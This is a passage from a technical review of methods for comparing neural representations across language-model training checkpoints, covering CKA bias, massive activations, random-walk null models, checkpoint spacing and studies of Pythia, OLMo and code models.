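The first term multiplies matching entries of the two tables, and the other two account for centering. Each *h* is unbiased when the researcher records every coordinate, but the ratio is biased. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. The remaining error is small. After a shuffle, debiased CKA has a mean of exactly zero and, for 1,000 tokens, a standard deviation of 0.0014. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports shuffled values of at most 0.00054 with 25,000 samples.

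Recording only some of a layer's coordinates causes the opposite error, making the corrected estimator's values too low on average, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025). Checkpoint studies can avoid this by using every coordinate.

Other measures also have chance levels above zero, and most have no such formula to correct for this. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any of these measures. They shuffle the rows of one table 200 times, take roughly the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold τ, and rescale the observed score *s* to (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if *s* is below τ. A raw score of 0.75 with a threshold of 0.68 becomes 0.22.

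The method assumes that the samples are interchangeable, but tokens in running text are not. For example, tokens at the same position in their documents share some features. If two checkpoints' representations were similar only in how they encode position, a full shuffle would destroy that similarity, and the original score would look well above chance. Shuffling only among tokens at the same position would show whether the representations are similar in any other way.

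Choosing the best-matching layer raises scores further, because the maximum of many chance values is higher than their average. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeat the choice of layer in every shuffle. In their comparison of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Shi and colleagues object that the layers with the largest effective dimension can set the threshold for all the others. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, CKA still rose with model size. Researchers studying checkpoints can avoid this dispute by comparing each layer with the same layer at another training step.

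### One direction with most of the variance

Using more tokens doesn't help if a single direction determines the score. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first. Early MLP layers produce these values, and attention heads then attend to those tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal direction holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Pythia-1.4B, its share is 96.4%.

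Suppose the first direction keeps its pattern over the tokens between two checkpoints, while training replaces everything else with unrelated features of the same total variance. CKA is still above 0.998 if the first direction holds 96.4% of the variance, and at least 0.84 if it holds 70%. Now suppose instead that the massive activations appear between the two checkpoints and all the other features stay exactly the same. If the new pattern is unrelated to the old features and holds 96.4% of the variance, CKA is below 0.04. In a model like this, a CKA curve mostly shows when the massive activations formed.

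Experiments confirm that CKA depends heavily on the dominant directions. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) deleted the first principal direction from a set of activations, and CKA between the result and the original fell to 0.27. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that CKA between neighbouring layers of LLaMA-2 chat models closely follows the correlation of their top three principal directions, but not that of their top ten.

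The cosine has the same weakness. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) compares the cosines between words' vectors before and after removing a few coordinates. In layer 11 of BERT, the cosines after removing one coordinate explain only 5% of the variance in the original cosines. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explain 82% after removing one coordinate and 23% after removing three.

The simplest precaution is to report the first direction's share of the variance at every checkpoint, and CKA both with and without that direction. However, the first direction may be an ordinary feature before the massive activations form, so removing it from each checkpoint separately can remove an ordinary feature from some checkpoints and the massive activations from others. Leaving out the tokens with extremely long vectors, and using the same remaining tokens at every checkpoint, avoids this problem but doesn't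 always remove the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token position, the first direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Scores and the model's behaviour

Even without massive activations, a direction with little variance can matter to the model. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* tests this directly by deleting principal directions from the 768-dimensional last layer of BERT-base, starting with those of least variance. After each deletion, the paper compares the reduced activations with the originals and trains a probe to classify the sentiment of sentences. It counts a change as detected once the change exceeds the difference between two BERT models trained from different seeds.

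CKA reached that threshold only after 97% of the directions were deleted, leaving about 23. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Procrustes distance reached the threshold with about 85% of directions deleted, when accuracy was about 70%, and PWCCA reached it with about 55% deleted, when accuracy was about 75%.

PWCCA failed the opposite test, however. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. The table gives the correlation between the paper's two rankings of networks, one by distance from a reference network and the other by difference from it in accuracy.

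| What varies | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of deleted directions | sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentence pairs that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | reasoning about numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

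Procrustes distance always performs nearly as well as the best measure, which is a reason to report it alongside CKA. The last row shows that models can differ in what they do on unusual inputs without any of the three measures tracking the difference, at least when researchers compute them on ordinary text.

CKA can also fall when the model's behaviour stays the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) generated two clouds of 10,000 points each in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cloud away from the other. The clouds stayed separate and neither changed internally, but CKA between the original and shifted data dropped below 0.2. They then took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved some of the images' vectors in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly zero, although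 one linear classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the vector of a single image out of 10,000 far enough had the same effect. Massive activations are a natural example, since they place a few tokens far from all the rest.

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce a chosen pattern of CKA scores while preserving their outputs. They made the first and last layers of an image network score as highly similar, with a slight loss of accuracy. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while the linear CKA between their representations tends to zero.

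Pre-training doesn't optimise CKA, and Davari and colleagues note that some of their transformations may not arise in many applications. The deletion test seems a more serious problem for comparing checkpoints, because a language model has many rare features with little variance, and CKA could stay near 1 while those features are still changing.

Functional tests such as model stitching can settle some of these cases. In stitching, the later layers of one network process activations from another, as in the experiment with fine-tuned copies of BERT. Stitching can also show an asymmetry between two networks, whereas CKA gives the same score in both directions. Brown and colleagues used a trained linear map to stitch together small language models that differed in their activation function, the nonlinear step inside each MLP layer. Activations from models with the function SoLU worked worse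 in models with the more common GeLU than the reverse. Brown and colleagues suggest that the GeLU models may represent strictly more of the information needed for prediction. Between two checkpoints, the same test could distinguish a model that has added features from one that has replaced old features with new ones.

### Baselines

A raw similarity score needs a baseline. Shuffling the tokens gives the score that sample size and dimension produce by themselves, but this is a weak baseline because almost any two language models represent the same text somewhat similarly.

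| Baseline | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled tokens | one checkpoint with a row-shuffled copy of the other | similarity due to sample size and dimension |
| Untrained network | step 0 with each later checkpoint | similarity due to the architecture and the input |
| Another seed | the same step in two training runs | similarity that any run of this kind would reach |
| Random subspaces | two random subspaces of the same size | overlap due to dimension |

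Comparing with the untrained network matters most in early layers. Each token has its own random embedding before training, so "cats" and "students" already have different representations in an early layer at step 0. Davari and colleagues compared three image networks, one trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels and one untrained. Their early layers had high CKA with each other, although the filters looked very different and probes showed that the layers weren't equally useful.

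A high similarity score is easier to interpret when compared with the score for a model trained from another seed. Suppose run A's checkpoint at step 20,000 has a CKA of 0.9 with run A's final checkpoint. If the final checkpoint of run B, which used a different seed, also has a CKA of 0.9 with run A's final checkpoint, then run A at step 20,000 is no closer to its own end state, by this measure, than an independent model is. This baseline works only for measures that ignore rotation, since runs with different seeds don't share coordinates.

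For principal angles, the chance level has a simple formula. Take two random subspaces of *k* dimensions in a space of *d* dimensions. The squared cosines of their angles add up to the sum of the squared entries of *M* = *Q*_Aᵀ*Q*_B. Each of the *k*² entries is the dot product of two random unit vectors, whose square averages 1/*d*. The total is therefore *k*²/*d*, and the mean over the *k* angles is

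mean squared cosine = *k*/*d*

For two unrelated ten-dimensional subspaces of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, the expected mean squared cosine is 0.013, which corresponds to an angle of 83°. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found angles of more than 80° between probes from different seeds, which is about what unrelated subspaces of that size would give. Larger subspaces overlap more by chance. With 100 dimensions out of 2,048, the mean squared cosine is 0.05, or 77°, and the smallest of the 100 angles is only about 65°. A study that reports only the smallest angle therefore needs to compare it with the smallest angle expected by chance.

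The chance level *k*/*d* can be too low for real models, because activations don't fill the space evenly. If two unrelated ten-dimensional probes both lie within the same 100 directions, the relevant *d* is 100 and their chance level is 0.1, or 72°. Training probes on shuffled labels gives a more realistic estimate.

Nearest-neighbour overlap has a low chance level. On average, *k*/(*n* − 1) of a token's *k* nearest neighbours at one checkpoint are also its neighbours in a shuffled table, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens on either list, as in the previous section, lowers this to about 0.5%. With more tokens, each token's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so smaller changes can replace them. Shi and colleagues point out that studies with different values of *k*/*n* measure agreement at different scales, so they can reach different conclusions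 about the same models.

### Similarity to the final checkpoint

A curve of similarity to the final checkpoint has to end at 1, and even the gradual rise before that point needn't mean that anything is converging. Consider a vector that starts at zero and moves at random, with *T* independent steps of the same length ℓ. In a space of thousands of dimensions, independent steps are almost perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. After *t* steps, the vector has a length of √*t* ℓ. The remaining steps are almost perpendicular to it, so its dot product with the final vector is about *t*ℓ², and

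cosine with the endpoint ≈ *t*ℓ² / (√*t* ℓ × √*T* ℓ) = √(*t*/*T*)

The cosine is 0.45 at 20% of training and 0.71 at the halfway point. The vector keeps changing throughout training, and its last step is as long as its first. Yet the cosine rises steeply at first and then more and more slowly, as it might for a feature that forms early and is then refined.

A falling learning rate makes the curve even steeper. If the length of each step is proportional to the learning rate, *t*/*T* is replaced by the sum of the squared learning rates up to step *t*, divided by the same sum over all *T* steps. The last column of the table uses Pythia's cosine schedule and ignores its short warm-up.

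| Share of training | Random walk, constant rate | Random walk, Pythia's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.996 |

With Pythia's schedule, a directionless walk's cosine with its final direction passes 0.9 at 41% of training. A researcher who used that threshold to define "settled" would conclude that the vector had settled before the middle of the run. A starting vector of substantial length raises the cosine further. If its squared length is *a*², the cosine at constant rate is √((*a*² + *t*ℓ²)/(*a*² + *T*ℓ²)), which is 0.71 at step 0 when *a*² = *T*ℓ².

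A similarity curve is evidence that a direction formed earlier than random movement would predict only if the curve lies above the appropriate null. Even then, the vector may still be changing. For example, if every step points the same way, the cosine is 1 from the first step, but the vector keeps growing.

The square-root formula applies to the cosine between two vectors, such as a feature's directions at two checkpoints, but not to CKA. Suppose each token's activation takes its own random walk from zero in 2,048 dimensions. At 20% of training, CKA with the endpoint is about 0.2 for a very large sample, but about 0.74 for 1,000 tokens, because comparing tokens with themselves biases it upward. Neither value is a realistic null for a language model, since one weight update moves many tokens' activations together. A better null can be simulated by adding random updates of realistic size to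 the initial weights, running the same text through the resulting artificial checkpoints, and computing CKA as for the real ones.

### Uneven gaps between checkpoints

Comparing adjacent checkpoints avoids a fixed endpoint, but the results then depend on how often the developers saved the model. In MultiBERTs, the gap between checkpoints grows from 20,000 to 100,000 steps after step 200,000. For the constant-rate random walk, the cosine is √(180/200), or 0.95, between steps 180,000 and 200,000, and √(200/300), or 0.82, between steps 200,000 and 300,000. A plot of adjacent checkpoints would therefore show a sudden drop in similarity after step 200,000 caused only by the wider spacing.

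The spacing of Pythia's checkpoints causes a different distortion. Their step numbers double from 1 to 512, and the random walk has a cosine of 0.71 between any step and its double. From step 1,000 onwards, the checkpoints are equally spaced, and the cosine rises from 0.71 between steps 1,000 and 2,000 to 0.995 between steps 100,000 and 101,000. The walk therefore seems to converge after a period of constant similarity, even though the process is the same throughout. The cosine rises because the vector grows longer, so steps of equal size turn it less.

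The safest correction is to compare only pairs with the same gap. For MultiBERTs, this means using steps 0, 100,000, 200,000 and so on, and leaving out the extra early checkpoints. To keep them, a researcher has to convert each distance to a rate, and the right divisor depends on the kind of movement. Steady movement in one direction covers a distance proportional to the gap, while a random walk covers a distance proportional to its square root. Dividing by the gap would thus make the random walk in MultiBERTs appear to slow by a factor of 2.2 at step 200,000. A researcher can tell which case applies by comparing checkpoints at several gaps within the same part of training, because doubling the gap doubles the distance if the movement is steady but multiplies it by about 1.4 if the movement is random.

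Measuring the distance between vectors also helps to distinguish a real slowdown from growth in vector length. In an unnormalised random walk, the vector moves the same distance on average every 1,000 steps throughout training, but the cosine similarity between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart rises towards 1 as the vector gets longer.

### Geometric stability

Raju uses "stability" for a property of a single set of activations, so measuring it involves no comparison between checkpoints. A researcher divides the coordinates at random into two halves and uses each half separately to calculate the cosine distance between every pair of inputs. The rank correlation between the two lists of distances measures how similarly the halves arrange the inputs. Raju's score, called Shesha, is the average of this correlation over 30 random divisions.

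Unlike CKA, geometric stability depends on the choice of coordinates. When Raju rotated one set of activations so that its principal directions became the coordinate axes, geometric stability fell from 0.90 to nearly zero, while CKA with the original stayed at 1. The rotation put each main feature in only one half of the coordinates, whereas each half had previously contained a mixture of all of them. In the experiment that deleted the first principal direction, CKA with the original fell to 0.27, but the geometric stability of what remained was 0.95.

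Geometric stability matters to researchers who study only some of a layer's neurons, because it indicates whether a different selection would give similar results. It can't show when learning ends. Every checkpoint in a run could score 0.95 even if the arrangement of the inputs changed completely from one checkpoint to the next, as long as both halves of the coordinates changed together.

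## Similarity of whole layers over the course of training

Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA in 2017 and tested it on networks including a language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of about a million words. The model was a stack of LSTM layers, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The researchers compared each layer at many points in training with the same layer at the end. The lower layers, closest to the input, reached their final form first. Two kinds of image classifier followed the same order, except for their very top layers.

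Raghu and colleagues then tested whether the lower layers of the image classifiers had finished learning. During training, they stopped updating (froze) the layers one after another from the bottom up. In a ten-layer convolutional network, for example, they would freeze the first layer after a tenth of training and the fifth halfway through. Networks trained this way classified new images slightly more accurately than networks whose layers were all trained to the end. This is stronger evidence than a similarity curve, because freezing a layer that still had something important to learn should have lowered accuracy.

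### A two-layer model without this order

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found a different order, with the first layer settling slightly after the second. They trained a two-layer LSTM on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia for 50 epochs (passes through the text) and compared its state after each epoch with the final model.

They suggest that the difference comes from the amount of data, since their model had already seen plenty of text in its early epochs. This is plausible because each weight update used 40 sequences of 35 tokens, so one epoch contains about 162,000 updates. If the first layer was ahead at the start, its lead could have disappeared before the first measurement. But the earlier model also had five layers instead of two, so data is only one possible reason.

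Saphra and Lopez also trained a second model from a different seed. Its SVCCA similarity to the first model's final state rose during training to at most about 0.64, which gives a baseline for the first model's own scores.

To find out what the layers were learning, they trained separate LSTMs to predict a property of the next word, such as its part of speech or the topic of the article, and computed the SVCCA similarity between these taggers and the language model after every epoch. The recurrent layers were most similar to the part-of-speech tagger. Similarity with the topic tagger was lowest and took longest to stabilise. It stayed below the similarity with a tagger trained on shuffled topics, perhaps because the language model discarded the wider context early in training and recovered it only gradually. The scores for a whole layer can thus level off at different times, depending on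 what the layer is compared with.

### Attention and MLP outputs in Pythia

The most detailed whole-layer study of transformers is *Tending Towards Stability* by Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024). They ran checkpoints of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on the last batch of the training data. For each attention and MLP layer, they used linear CKA to compare the vectors the layer adds to the residual stream at each checkpoint with those it adds at the final one.

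Larger models approached their final state sooner and more steadily. The table gives the CKA at 20% of training, averaged over layers, and the angle corresponding to each value.

| Model | Activations | CKA with the final checkpoint | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | MLP | 0.8 | 37° |
| Pythia-2.8B | attention | 0.7 | 46° |
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | both | about 0.5 | 60° |

Earlier layers settled first in models of every size. The larger models had a higher average because more of their later layers also settled early. In the smaller models, many layers reached their final state only towards the end of training.

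Diehl Martinez and colleagues conclude that nearly all layers of the larger models stabilise within the first 20% of training, but their scores show only that these layers already resemble their final state by then. If a layer has 100 independent features of equal strength and training replaces some of them with new ones, CKA equals the share that remains. A score of 0.8 would mean that 20 of the 100 features present at the 20% mark are gone by the end of training, and a score of 0.7 would mean that 30 are. The number replaced could be smaller, because CKA also falls when training strengthens some features more than others.

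The study's explicit threshold for early convergence is much lower. To relate convergence to a layer's other properties, Diehl Martinez and colleagues count a layer as converging early if its CKA is at least 0.45 by 10% of training. In the example with equal features, 55 of the 100 features could still be replaced in a layer that just meets this threshold. The threshold can separate faster layers from slower ones, but a layer that meets it may still be changing.

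The small models' scores are hard to distinguish from what undirected movement would produce. If each token's activation followed an independent random walk, with step sizes set by Pythia's learning-rate schedule, CKA with the endpoint would be about 0.47 at 20% of training for a large sample. This null model is crude, but it is a reason not to interpret a CKA of 0.5 as meaning that a layer is half finished.

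Comparing model sizes is more informative than any single score, since the models share their training data. However, the peak learning rate was 0.001 for the 70M model and about six times lower, 0.00016, for the 2.8B model. Smaller updates could make activations look more stable even if size had no effect of its own. There was also only one run per size.

### Effective rank and early convergence

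Diehl Martinez and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weight matrices through which each layer writes to the residual stream. A matrix may have 64 input dimensions and still send nearly all of its output along a few directions. Effective rank measures how many directions it uses. The researcher divides the matrix's singular values by their sum, so that they become shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and computes

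effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ)

proportional effective rank = effective rank / number of available dimensions

For four equal singular values, the effective rank is 4 and the proportional effective rank is 1. If one of the four makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the effective rank is 2.6 and the proportional effective rank is 0.64. Dividing the effective rank by the number of dimensions makes small and large models comparable.

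The larger Pythia models used a slightly larger share of their dimensions, and this share levelled off early. In the smaller models it kept falling, especially in later layers. Diehl Martinez and colleagues labelled each layer by whether it converged early (the 0.45 threshold) and whether it had high rank. For weights, high rank means a proportional effective rank of at least 0.95 at the end of training. For gradients, it means at least 90% of the highest value in any layer. The table shows the Matthews correlation between the two labels, which is 1 if they agree for every layer and 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

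| Model | Layers | Attention, weights | Attention, gradients | MLP, weights | MLP, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 160M | 12 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 410M | 24 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The perfect correlations come from the models with the fewest layers. If each label applied to three of six layers at random, the two labels would match on every layer 1 time in 20. A single mismatch among six layers can also lower the correlation from 1 to 0.63. The correlations for attention in the larger models are harder to attribute to chance.

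The correlation doesn't show that high rank makes a layer settle sooner. In the smaller models, later layers both settle late and lose rank, so depth alone could produce the correlation. Settling could also affect rank. Diehl Martinez and colleagues attribute the low gradient rank of the 2.8B model's attention layers to those layers having already settled. They call the relationship purely correlational and propose raising a layer's effective rank to see whether it then converges faster.

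*Pico* (Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues, 2025) describes software that could be used for such an experiment. It trains small language models and records their activations, gradients and weights along the way. One of the paper's case studies uses ReLoRA, a training method that restricts updates to a small number of directions at a time. *Investigating ReLoRA* (2025) reports that the proportional effective rank of the weights declines throughout ReLoRA training but stays flat in ordinary training, except in the attention matrices of the smallest model, where the two methods hardly differ. If rank affects convergence, activations in the ReLoRA models should approach their final state more slowly. The case study in *Pico* doesn't test this, because it measures grammatical accuracy and the numerical conditioning of the gradients, not CKA between checkpoints. ReLoRA made both measures worse,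 and whatever caused that could also slow convergence.

### Dictionaries built from real activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, obtained much later dates with a different measure. They represent a layer by a dictionary of activations that the model actually produced. The method goes through a text and does the following for each token:

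1. It tries to rebuild the token's activation as a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries. At each step it picks the entry that best matches what is still missing.
2. If the squared error is above a threshold, it adds the activation to the dictionary.
3. It labels the new entry with the text and the token that produced it.

Because each entry has a label, dictionaries from two checkpoints can be compared as lists of tokens. As in nearest-neighbour overlap, the score is the share of all listed tokens that appear on both lists. This measure is strict, so two dictionaries of 10,000 entries score 0.82 if they share 9,000 entries and 0.67 if they share 8,000.

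Leask and colleagues built dictionaries for Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M every 10,000 training steps, for every layer except the last, and compared them with the dictionaries of the final checkpoint. Only the first two layers reached a similarity of 1 before the final checkpoint, and they did so in the last third of training. At the second-to-last checkpoint, similarity decreased with layer depth.

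| | Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery | Leask and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 2.8 billion parameters | 410 million parameters |
| Activations | what each attention or MLP layer adds | residual stream |
| Measure | linear CKA | overlap of dictionary entries |
| Main influence on the score | the strongest directions | tokens that are hard to rebuild from other tokens |
| Effect of doubling every activation | none | squared errors quadruple, so more tokens enter the dictionary |
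| Standard for convergence | at least 0.45 by 10% of training | 1 |

The two studies' findings are closer than their different convergence times suggest. Diehl Martinez and colleagues also found that most layers of Pythia-160M differ from their final state for most of training, and their claim about the first 20% concerns larger models, which Leask and colleagues did not test. For the model sizes in both studies, the main difference is how sensitive each measure is to small changes. A slight change in an activation would barely affect CKA, but in Leask and colleagues' method it can move the activation's error across the threshold, and the new entry then affects which later tokens the method adds.

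This sensitivity helps in telling layers apart. Leask and colleagues repeated the test of matching each layer of a network with the same layer of a network trained from another seed. For five copies of GPT-2 medium, dictionary overlap found the right layer 89% of the time, linear CKA 61% and SVCCA 44%. But a measure can distinguish neighbouring layers well without establishing how much overlap a finished layer should have. When Leask and colleagues pooled the dictionaries of all layers, copies of GPT-2 with the same architecture but different seeds had an overlap of only 0.56 to 0.59. An overlap well below 1 is therefore compatible with two models having learned much the same things.

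The method also does not isolate changes in features. Because the error threshold is fixed, the dictionary depends on the length of the activations. If activations grow during training but keep the same arrangement, more tokens will still exceed the threshold. Rescaling the activations at every checkpoint to the same average length would remove this effect.

### Why earlier layers might settle first

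Both Pythia studies found that earlier layers settle first, as in the five-layer LSTM. Part of this order may come from measuring activations, because a layer's activations depend on the weights of every layer below it. Suppose all layers change equally between two checkpoints, and each lowers the similarity of the activations passing through it by 2%. The similarity is then 0.98 after one layer and 0.62 after 24. The last layer would appear to settle much later than the first, even though the weights of both changed equally.

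Changes in real layers don't compound so simply, but a researcher can measure the effect directly by feeding the final model's activations into a layer from an earlier checkpoint and comparing its output with that of the same layer in the final model. This comparison would exclude differences caused by changes in lower layers.

There are also several explanations for why the lower layers themselves might stop early. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists three from earlier research:

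- deeper layers move further from their starting weights, while shallow ones stay close to theirs;
- the loss varies more smoothly with the weights of shallow layers, so they reach a good solution sooner;
- as the loss falls, the gradients that reach shallow layers become too small to change them.

Of the last two, one means that the layer has found a good solution, and the other means that it has stopped learning, possibly without finding one. Comparing each checkpoint with both the untrained and the final model would help to distinguish them. A layer that stopped near the start for lack of gradient would still resemble the untrained model, whereas a layer that learned quickly would differ from the untrained model and resemble the final one.

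The order can also reverse when researchers measure a different property. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracks the effective number of dimensions that activations occupy in small transformers. In all 32 combinations of eight tasks and four model sizes, this number fell most in the layers closest to the output before the model acquired the task. In one case it was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. After the models acquired the task, the middle layers expanded again while the last layer stayed compressed. But in Pythia and OLMo models, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found the same sequence of changes in dimensionality at different depths. These results don't contradict the order found with CKA, because a layer can keep the same number of dimensions while replacing what they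 represent, but they do make "lower layers finish first" too broad as a general rule.

### Middle layers after accuracy levels off

To choose checkpoints for their crosscoders, Bayazit and colleagues computed checkpoint grids for Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. Each cell is the cosine similarity between two checkpoints' matching middle-layer activations, averaged over sentences from tests of subject–verb agreement. They plotted the grids as heatmaps next to the models' accuracy on the same tests.

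Between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90%, and its activations changed sharply. OLMo-1B shifted at 2 and 4 billion tokens and consolidated further near 33 billion. After that, its activations kept changing while its accuracy stayed mostly the same. BLOOM-1B's accuracy jumped at 6 billion tokens and levelled off by 55 billion, and its activations continued to change by smaller amounts up to 341 billion.

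| Model | Accuracy levels off | Last checkpoint | Share of training at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens | 1.4% |
| OLMo-1B | 33 billion tokens | 3 trillion tokens | 1.1% |
| BLOOM-1B | 55 billion tokens | 341 billion tokens | 16% |

About 99% of OLMo-1B's training therefore took place after it had learned most of what these tests measure. The heatmap doesn't show whether its features for agreement were still changing during that time, because it combines all the information in an activation into one cosine. The activation for "students" also contains information about the word's meaning, its position and what might come next, and the model can keep improving on these while its accuracy on agreement stays the same. Bayazit and colleagues provide more specific evidence. Using crosscoders, they found new grammatical features in Pythia-1B after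 accuracy had levelled off.

### How much of the change is rotation

A falling cosine can also mean that the activations have rotated together, which would not affect CKA. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tests this by comparing the third layer of a Pythia-70M model at step 3,000 (2% of training) and at the final step, 143,000. A reconstruction fitted to a checkpoint's own activations explained 91% of their variance. One carried over from the other checkpoint had a larger error than always predicting the average activation, but after the best rotation it explained 73% of the variance.

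The rotation was large. Its distance from no rotation at all, ‖*R* − *I*‖, was 16.8, compared with 32 for a random rotation in the layer's 512 dimensions. Since ‖*R* − *I*‖² = 2*d* − 2 tr(*R*), the average cosine between a coordinate axis and its rotated position is

tr(*R*)/*d* = 1 − 16.8²/(2 × 512) ≈ 0.72

which corresponds to an angle of about 44°. Rotation does not account for everything, though, because the reconstruction still explained 18 percentage points less than one fitted to the same checkpoint. The result concerns one layer of a very small model, so it can't determine how much of the late change in OLMo-1B is rotation. Bayazit and colleagues' comparison could answer that if they recomputed the heatmap after the best rotation for each pair of checkpoints.

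The relations between whole layers can also be very similar in different runs. *Logic Before Language* (2026) computes CKA between every pair of layers within each of its models, which were trained from three seeds for 10 billion tokens each. The resulting patterns correlated above 0.99 across seeds. Some of these models started from transformer blocks already trained on formal logic, which may have contributed to the agreement. Two runs can have the same pattern of similarity between layers even if they store their features in different directions.

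### Stable predictions from changing neurons

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) tracks individual neurons in the MLP layers of a newer open model, OpenCoder-1.5B, across 35 checkpoints from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The learning rate was constant over this period, so a falling rate cannot explain any slowdown in drift.

Wilam examined 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for" and the function "len". For each element, Wilam identified the 5% of the model's 147,456 MLP neurons that responded most strongly to the element in its usual role, compared with the same token in other roles. At the same checkpoint, two versions of the test prompts produced sets of neurons that overlapped by 84%, so a turnover of 16% is measurement noise.

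For 16 of the elements, Python's grammar determines something about the next token, such as the colon after "for x in y". The model's loss at these positions reached its minimum within the first 4% of training, but the neurons kept changing. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, turnover beyond the noise was 40% just after the loss reached its minimum and still 30% at the end of training.

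Wilam then removed neurons to test whether the changing sets mattered. At the end of training, removing the current set raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms) more than removing a random set of the same size. Removing the set from the 4% mark raised it by only 0.14 nats more, which was not distinguishable from the effect of removing a random set. The model's predictions therefore depended on the current neurons, and most of the old ones were no longer especially important. However, 57% of the neurons that left a set later returned to it, compared with 17% of matched neurons that were outside the set at the same time.

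Wilam detected no settling in any of the 169 sets. To test the method, Wilam added artificial examples of settling to the data. The method detected 99% of the abrupt examples at any date between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. It also detected nearly all the gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or later, so some sets may have settled gradually late in training.

The layer as a whole can still have a high CKA despite this turnover. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activity. If one neuron stops responding to "for" and another with the same output vector starts, the sum stays the same and so does CKA. Wilam's probe results are consistent with a stable output. At the three checkpoints tested, a linear probe still recognised the Python elements from the model's activations with a median accuracy of at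 least 99.8%.

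## Subspaces that carry linguistic and conceptual information

A similarity score for a whole layer combines every property the model represents there. To track one property, researchers can find the directions that carry it at each checkpoint and compare only those directions.

### How a probe defines a subspace

A linear probe for ten word classes scores each class by taking the dot product of a token's activation with that class's weight vector, then converts the ten scores into probabilities. Moving the activation at right angles to all ten vectors changes none of the scores, so the probe uses only the part of the activation that lies in the subspace the vectors span. The principal angles between two checkpoints' probe subspaces measure how far the subspace has shifted.

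Only nine of the ten dimensions affect the probabilities, because adding the same vector to all ten weight vectors changes every score by the same amount. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, subtract the average weight vector and keep the remaining nine directions. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues use the full set of weight vectors, so the labels leave one direction undetermined. This matters most for tasks with two classes, where the subspace has only two dimensions.

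Their probe also takes a weighted average of the embeddings and all 12 layers of BERT, and it learns the weights along with the directions. If the best layer for a task changes, the angle can change even if no feature has moved within any layer.

### What description length adds to accuracy

Accuracy measures only whether the correct label gets the highest probability. If training raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.99 for every token, accuracy stays at 100%, although the model now represents the property more clearly.

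Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure from data compression. Suppose two people have the same activations, but only one has the labels and wants to send them in as few bits as possible. With a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending the label costs −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.74 bits for 0.6 and 0.015 bits for 0.99. The receiver also needs the probe, so its weights add to the cost:

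codelength = −Σ log₂ *p*(label | activation) + cost of the probe's weights

The probe's weights follow a probability distribution, and the first term is an average over it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and a prior that favours weights of zero. A probe that needs only a few imprecise weights takes few bits to send.

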